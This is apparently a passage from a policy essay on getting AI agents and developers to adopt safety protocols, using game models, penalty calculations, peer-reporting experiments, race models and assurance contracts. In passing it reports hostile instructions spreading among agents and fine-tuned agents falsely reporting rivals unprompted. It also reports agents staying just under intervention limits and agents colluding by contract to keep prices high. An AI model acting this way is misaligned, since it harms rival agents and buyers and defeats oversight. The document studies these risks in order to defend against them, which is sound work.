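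It is also uncertain whether drivers become more aggressive as automated vehicles spread. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, put 63 people in a driving simulator with different shares of automated trucks. As the share rose from 20% to 80%, the proportion of following time that drivers spent at gaps under 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. They followed trucks more often and left more room behind them than behind other vehicles, but they did not change how closely they followed either type.

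The study doesn't rule out the behaviour in Song's model, because it measured following rather than cutting in and its vehicles were 15-metre trucks. Chen, Jiang and colleagues also cite a 2023 simulator study by de Zwart and colleagues in which drivers followed more closely as the share of automated vehicles increased.

### The best case for the comparison and the best case against it

The comparison with distancing is most convincing for hostile instructions. The same math describes how they spread among agents and how a disease spreads among people, and an unprotected agent becomes safer as others adopt protection. Protecting four agents out of 128 almost cleared an outbreak.

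But the protected agents in Cowpox succeeded because their cure spread, and distancing has no equivalent. If they had just avoided infection, protecting 3% of agents would have lowered an R of 4 to only about 3.9, by the rule of thumb from *Bending the Curve*, and the outbreak would have continued. A protocol that only tells agents to ignore hostile messages would need far wider adoption, unless the few agents that follow it are the main spreaders.

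The best case against the comparison is that AI agents compete and can do harm even while complying. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* describes how uncompromised trading agents can spread the effect of false news by acting on it correctly. Their trades move prices, and other agents react to those prices. Protecting each agent from hostile instructions would not stop this. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) warns that a protected agent can still take part in a compromised group, for example if other agents distribute a harmful "vaccine".

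Distancing has a similar gap, though. In the simulation by Sajjadi and colleagues, distancing did little when the contaminated floor was very infectious. A shared forum or price feed can likewise spread harm between AI agents. The comparison can still work for the route that a protocol blocks, if researchers count harm through other routes separately.

The effect of competition is harder to determine. With refusals and testing before release, a company that abstains could gain most of its lead over compliers by taking their business, and studies of distancing don't help estimate how large that share would be.

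## Reducing the gain from abstaining

A remedy for abstaining has to change whatever makes abstaining advantageous, which differs between protocols. The remedies needed in the worked examples differ in size, and only some can end once adoption has grown.

| Example | Why agents abstain | What would be enough | Can the remedy end later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims (the linear game) | Skipping a check gains an agent 7, whatever the others do | An expected penalty above 7 at every share of compliers | No |
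| Screening messages | Screening is worth less once others do it | A charge above 5 on abstainers | No |
| Reporting fraud | Too few others are likely to report | Six agents that commit together | Yes |
| Two-developer race at a risk of 0.7 | Most rivals don't comply | Moving adoption past about 82% | Yes |

In the linear game, an expected penalty of 6 doesn't deter an agent from skipping its check, because the agent still gains 1 by skipping. Smaller charges help in the screening example, where adoption stalls at a share of (10 + t)/15 if abstainers are charged t. A charge of 2 raises that share from two thirds to 80%.

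In the race, a regulator could start with a penalty above 22.5 per round, the abstainer's lead when almost nobody complies. It could lower the penalty as adoption grows and end it after the tipping point. But the version with ten developers has no tipping point, so ending the penalty in that version would undo the growth in adoption. Developers abandoning the protocol as the penalty falls would be a warning sign.

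Penalties can also produce more compliance than necessary. A fine above 10 for not reporting the fraudulent seller would make all ten agents report, although six reports are enough. The four extra reports would cost their senders 40 in total.

### Penalties that sometimes hit compliers

Suppose an enforcer penalises an abstainer with probability d and, by mistake, a complier with probability f. If the penalty is F, abstaining raises an agent's expected penalty by (d − f)F. Deterrence in the linear game therefore requires:

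(d − f) × F > 7

| Detection rate d | False-penalty rate f | Penalty must exceed | Complier's average loss at that penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 8.75 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 14 | 4.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 35 | 21 |

In the last row, each complier loses 21 to mistaken penalties but gains only 20 from full compliance, so the agents would be better off without checks or enforcement. This happens whenever f is more than about 74% of d, unless the enforcer returns the fines to the group.

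Wrongful penalties also make up a larger share of all penalties as adoption grows. Take 100 agents, with d at 0.8 and f at 0.3. When half of them comply, the enforcer penalises 40 abstainers and 15 compliers. When 90% comply, it penalises 8 abstainers and 27 compliers. Most of the penalised agents have then complied, though the fall in total penalties from 55 to 35 can look like success. An enforcer could discover this by reinvestigating a random sample of its cases.

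*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists sanctions for AI agents other than fines, such as cutting off their tools or shared memory, making them less likely to win valuable transactions, and restricting their access to other agents. These work only if the operator can't easily register the same agent under a new name. If registering a new name costs 1, a sanction on the old name can't deter much more than a fine of 1 would.

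### When abstainers report compliers

A platform that can't inspect every agent may ask agents to report each other, but an abstainer can then gain an advantage by filing false reports against competitors. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated this in three environments: agents marketing products on social media, chatbots competing for users, and fishing companies sharing a lake. In each environment, half of the agents were meant to follow the rules. The other half either were prompted to win by any means or ran on a model the researchers had fine-tuned on unrelated harmful material, such as insecure code and bad medical advice.

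Under the simplest rule, the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. In the social media and chatbot environments, when the bad agents were fine-tuned, this rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained or told these bad agents to misuse reports. In the fishery, the fine-tuned agents mostly reported real violations, and the rule worked better. Ye and Steinhardt argue that this is because a marketer gains when any rival is removed, whereas a fishing company gains most when the rivals removed are those that overfish.

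They then tested four improvements:

- **Checked reports:** A small AI model examines each report before the platform removes anyone. An agent that files a false report loses nothing and can try again.
- **Removal for false reports:** If the check rejects a report, the platform removes the agent that filed it. This deters lying but also removes honest agents that make a mistake.
- **Reliability scores:** Each agent has a score of (2 + valid reports)/(3 + valid reports + false reports). The platform checks an accused agent only when its accusers' scores add up to at least two thirds, which is the score of a newcomer.
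- **Escalating scores:** Each further false report carries more weight than the one before, so offsetting it takes more valid reports.

Without escalation, an agent can protect its score by mixing accurate reports with false ones. The table shows the scores of two such agents. In the last column, the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on.

| Record | Each false report counts as 1 | Each counts as 3 | Each counts for more than the last |
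|---|---|---|---|
| 3 valid, 3 false | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 30 valid, 30 false | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

Ye and Steinhardt compared the rules by measuring how many violators each one removed for a given number of innocent agents removed. A result of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better. The first three columns are for fine-tuned bad agents. The last column gives each rule's worst result across all 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent.

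| Rule | Social media | Chatbots | Fishery | Worst of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked reports | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Removal for false reports | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Reliability scores | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Escalating scores | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Escalating scores came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. In 8 of them, they also needed less computing for checks than examining every report did. Removing agents for false reports worked best when the bad agents had explicit instructions to abuse the system, because those agents lied often and got caught.

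The escalating formula lowers an honest agent's score as its mistakes accumulate, which 15-round simulations would hardly reveal. If each mistake counts as above, an honest agent that is wrong in 10% of its reports has a score of 0.36 after 100 reports and 0.06 after 1,000. A permanent marketplace would have to forgive old mistakes, or its most active honest reporters would lose their influence. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes escalating sanctions over a window of 50 rounds and quarantining malfunctioning agents instead of punishing them. A quarantined agent can return once its operator has repaired it. The paper supports this design with an informal argument rather than a test.

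Ye and Steinhardt always used equal numbers of good and bad agents, so their results don't show whether the scores would protect compliers equally well when 90% of agents comply. They also compared the rules by removals instead of earnings. Removing bad agents stops them from profiting further, but data on removals don't show how large a penalty would persuade them to comply.

### Making compliance cheaper

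In the linear game, an agent gets back 3 from its own check, so it would check voluntarily if a check cost less than 3 instead of 10. In the screening example, full compliance becomes stable once screening costs less than 5.

A subsidy of 5 for screening would change an agent's incentives as much as a charge of 5 for abstaining. But if everyone complies, every agent continues to receive the subsidy, while nobody pays the charge. Better software that halves the cost of screening avoids the expense of the subsidy.

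The main danger is that developers take more risk when safety becomes easier to achieve. In Gan's model of three AI labs, suppose safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the labs kept spending 50% of their computing power on making AI more capable, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise that share to 61%, and the probability falls only to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tested, this response cancelled 26–34% of the safety gain. In practice, it would show up as faster releases whenever safety tools improve.

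Requiring more safety work without limiting speed has a similar drawback. If each lab in the model had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety research instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would still be 54%. If a common limit on speed also applied, it would be 4%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, each lab would therefore have as much to gain from racing as before. The model does not measure how well the audits would work.

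### Punishing or rewarding rivals in a race

Developers could also enforce safety on each other. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds this possibility to a model of a race between two developers. A safe developer can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting its misconduct or refusing to collaborate. It can also speed up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

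Suppose punishment cuts an unsafe rival's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If the punisher's own speed falls from 1 to 0.7, the punisher now wins the race. If the punisher's speed falls to zero, the rival still wins but needs about 198 rounds instead of 67. Even this punishment helps in the model, because the rival's payoff depends on the prize per round rather than the total, so the delay reduces it. Under the formulas of Han and colleagues, punishers tend to replace unsafe developers once the risk of losing everything exceeds about 0.60, whereas safe developers that don't punish need a risk above 0.78.

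Punishment can do harm when the risk is low. At a risk of 0.2, two unsafe developers earn about 62 each per round, while two safe ones earn 51 each. If punishment sets the punisher back a little and the target a lot, safe work can spread anyway. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, again counting only developers' earnings.

Rewards did not cause over-regulation in the model, but they created another free-rider problem. A safe developer that accepted help but gave none moved faster than the helper and won the race, so helpers stayed rare, although they could start a shift away from unsafe work. In the range of risks where developers needed outside pressure to work safely, punishment reduced unsafe work at least as much as rewards did, unless a reward required a large sacrifice from the giver and gave the recipient a much larger benefit.

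Han and colleagues suggest rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and punishment when the risk is clearly high. A reward scheme is failing if many developers take support and few offer it.

### Making safety a condition of entry

Excluding abstainers works even if they keep much of the benefit. In the linear game, full compliance is stable if each check brings an abstainer less than about 2.2, compared with 3 for a complier. But weaker exclusion makes it harder to get compliance started. Joining is worthwhile once four agents comply if abstainers receive 1 from each check, but only once eight comply if abstainers receive 2.

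A market can go further and refuse to admit agents that don't meet a safety standard. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for markets where AI agents trade with each other. Before it could trade, an agent would have to meet minimum standards, such as resisting manipulation and stopping when an authorised overseer tells it to. It would also need a cryptographic identity tied to its verified legal owner, which would make it harder for an operator to escape a penalty by starting again under another name.

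For high-stakes tasks, an agent would also have to post a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Under the penalty formula, if the overseer catches 20% of abstainers and wrongly condemns 2% of compliers, a bond above about 39 is enough to deter abstaining in the linear game. A bond also ties up money, which small operators may find harder to spare.

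Tomašev and colleagues would also charge agents for harm to shared resources. For instance, an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone, so it would pay a higher fee for each entry.

They identify several ways in which their plan could fail:

- Safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so cheaper agents may undercut the safe ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that certified agents will be able to charge more. If certified agents lose sales even so, the certificate is not worth enough to buyers.
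- Agents may stay just below the limits that trigger an intervention. A cluster of agents slightly under a published limit would be a sign of this. The proposed response is to keep some triggers secret and change them.
- Powerful companies, or the agents themselves, may gain control of the body that decides who can enter. One sign would be a body that rejects newcomers for faults it tolerates in established firms.

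Trade may move to markets with laxer rules, which is why Tomašev and colleagues want common international standards. They acknowledge that many of their measures still need development. Entry rules can also shut out those who comply but can't prove it, as happens to honest bots when websites block AI agents.

### Starting with the agents that matter most

When a few agents cause most of the harm, an enforcer can start with them and monitor far fewer agents. But the incentive problem remains and may be worse, because the most influential agents may also gain the most by abstaining.

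Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) tested a version of this approach in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* by modelling the race on networks. In some networks every developer had the same number of rivals, and in others a few developers had very many. They then made the best-connected developers work safely no matter what they earned.

Where safe work was better for developers as a whole, converting a few of these hubs moved much of the rest of the population towards safety. In long races, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, converting one hub among 1,000 developers was usually enough to make all of them work safely.

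The same influence did harm in long races where the risk was low and unsafe work earned developers more. Converting a few hubs there quickly stopped unsafe work that should have continued, judged by developers' earnings. In short races, the approach failed with too few converted developers, even when the researchers gave them extra funding or speed.

The results also depend on hubs earning more than other developers. Hubs earn more because they take part in more races, and developers in the model copy neighbours that earn more. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of rivals, uneven networks behaved much like even ones. An AI company might watch a large rival closely without copying its safety practices, so getting a few big companies to adopt those practices could achieve less than the model predicts.

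Gan's labs don't copy each other, and restraint by one of them reduces risk only 27% as much as a common rule would. An enforcer that starts with a few key developers should therefore watch the others and extend the rule quickly if business and risky work move to them.

### Commitments that take effect only if others join

An agent that fears being the only one to comply can promise to comply if enough others do. Economists call this an assurance contract. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents could use such agreements to give up risky activities for as long as others do the same.

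In the linear game, the result depends on how many signatures the contract needs. The figures below assume that exactly that many agents sign.

| Signatures needed | A signer earns | An outsider earns | What a signer would lose by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| 7 | 11 | 21 | 11 |
| 10 | 20 | – | 20 |

No signer gains by refusing, because the contract would then fail and everyone would earn zero. But if the contract needs only four of the ten agents to sign, the other six free-ride, and a fifth agent would earn less by signing than by staying out. Requiring all ten signatures eliminates free-riding but lets a single stubborn or malfunctioning agent block the contract.

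Nobody signing can also be an equilibrium, since one signature changes nothing. *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (2026) shows that even a small cost of signing can keep people from signing if they doubt that others will. Suppose signing the ten-agent contract costs 1 and brings 20 if everyone signs. Signing is then worthwhile only if there is at least a 5% chance that all nine others sign. If they decide independently, each must be at least about 72% likely to sign. A contract that stays just short of its threshold may reflect doubt about others rather than opposition to the protocol.

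AI agents seem able to use conditional commitments when something enforces them. In experiments with six AI models in four games, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved:

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Information about a partner's past behaviour | 23–32% |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% |
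| A mediator that acts according to how many agents use it | 70% |
| A contract with payments that depend on each agent's actions | 80% |

With a mediator, Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 86% and the older GPT-4o 24%. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to the models that earned most, mediators and contracts reached almost 100%. But the software carried out every agreement automatically, so none could be broken. Real safety contracts would face the detection problems described above.

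In the race model of Han and colleagues, two developers can pledge before a race to work safely, and the pledge binds only if both make it. A developer that pledges and then works unsafely loses speed as a punishment. One that openly refuses to pledge isn't punished, but developers willing to pledge respond by working unsafely too.

This response removes most of the reason to refuse. At a risk of 0.6, an abstainer earns about 61 per round against a rival that always works safely. Against a rival that works safely only under a joint pledge, a developer earns 31 if it abstains and 51 if it pledges and keeps its word. When the risk is low, developers refuse to pledge and work unsafely, so the scheme avoids what Han and colleagues call over-regulation. This may be worse for the public, because each refusal leads two developers to work unsafely instead of one.

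The main weakness is that developers can pledge and then work unsafely. Some do this if punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as it slows the cheat. A regulator would then see many pledges but little change in behaviour. *Trust or Check?* (2026) describes a similar effect in a model where users decide how closely to monitor developers. When enforcement is weak in that model, unsafe developers can persist or even dominate.

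AI labs' current voluntary commitments lack even a weak version of this punishment. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), labs define the risks, judge their own compliance and revise their promises unilaterally. When one lab weakens its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow.

Agents might make firmer promises than companies, but an agent's operator can still stop it from keeping them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that even if an agent's weights are modified so that it takes the promised action, the user can shut the agent down.

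Promises that nobody can break can also be dangerous. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that they can make extortion more effective, and *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) notes that an agreement may benefit its parties while harming others. The ten shopping agents could use the same kind of contract to check their claims or to keep prices high. If prices rose after they signed and false claims stayed as common as before, buyers would have reason to suspect that the agents were using the contract to keep prices high.
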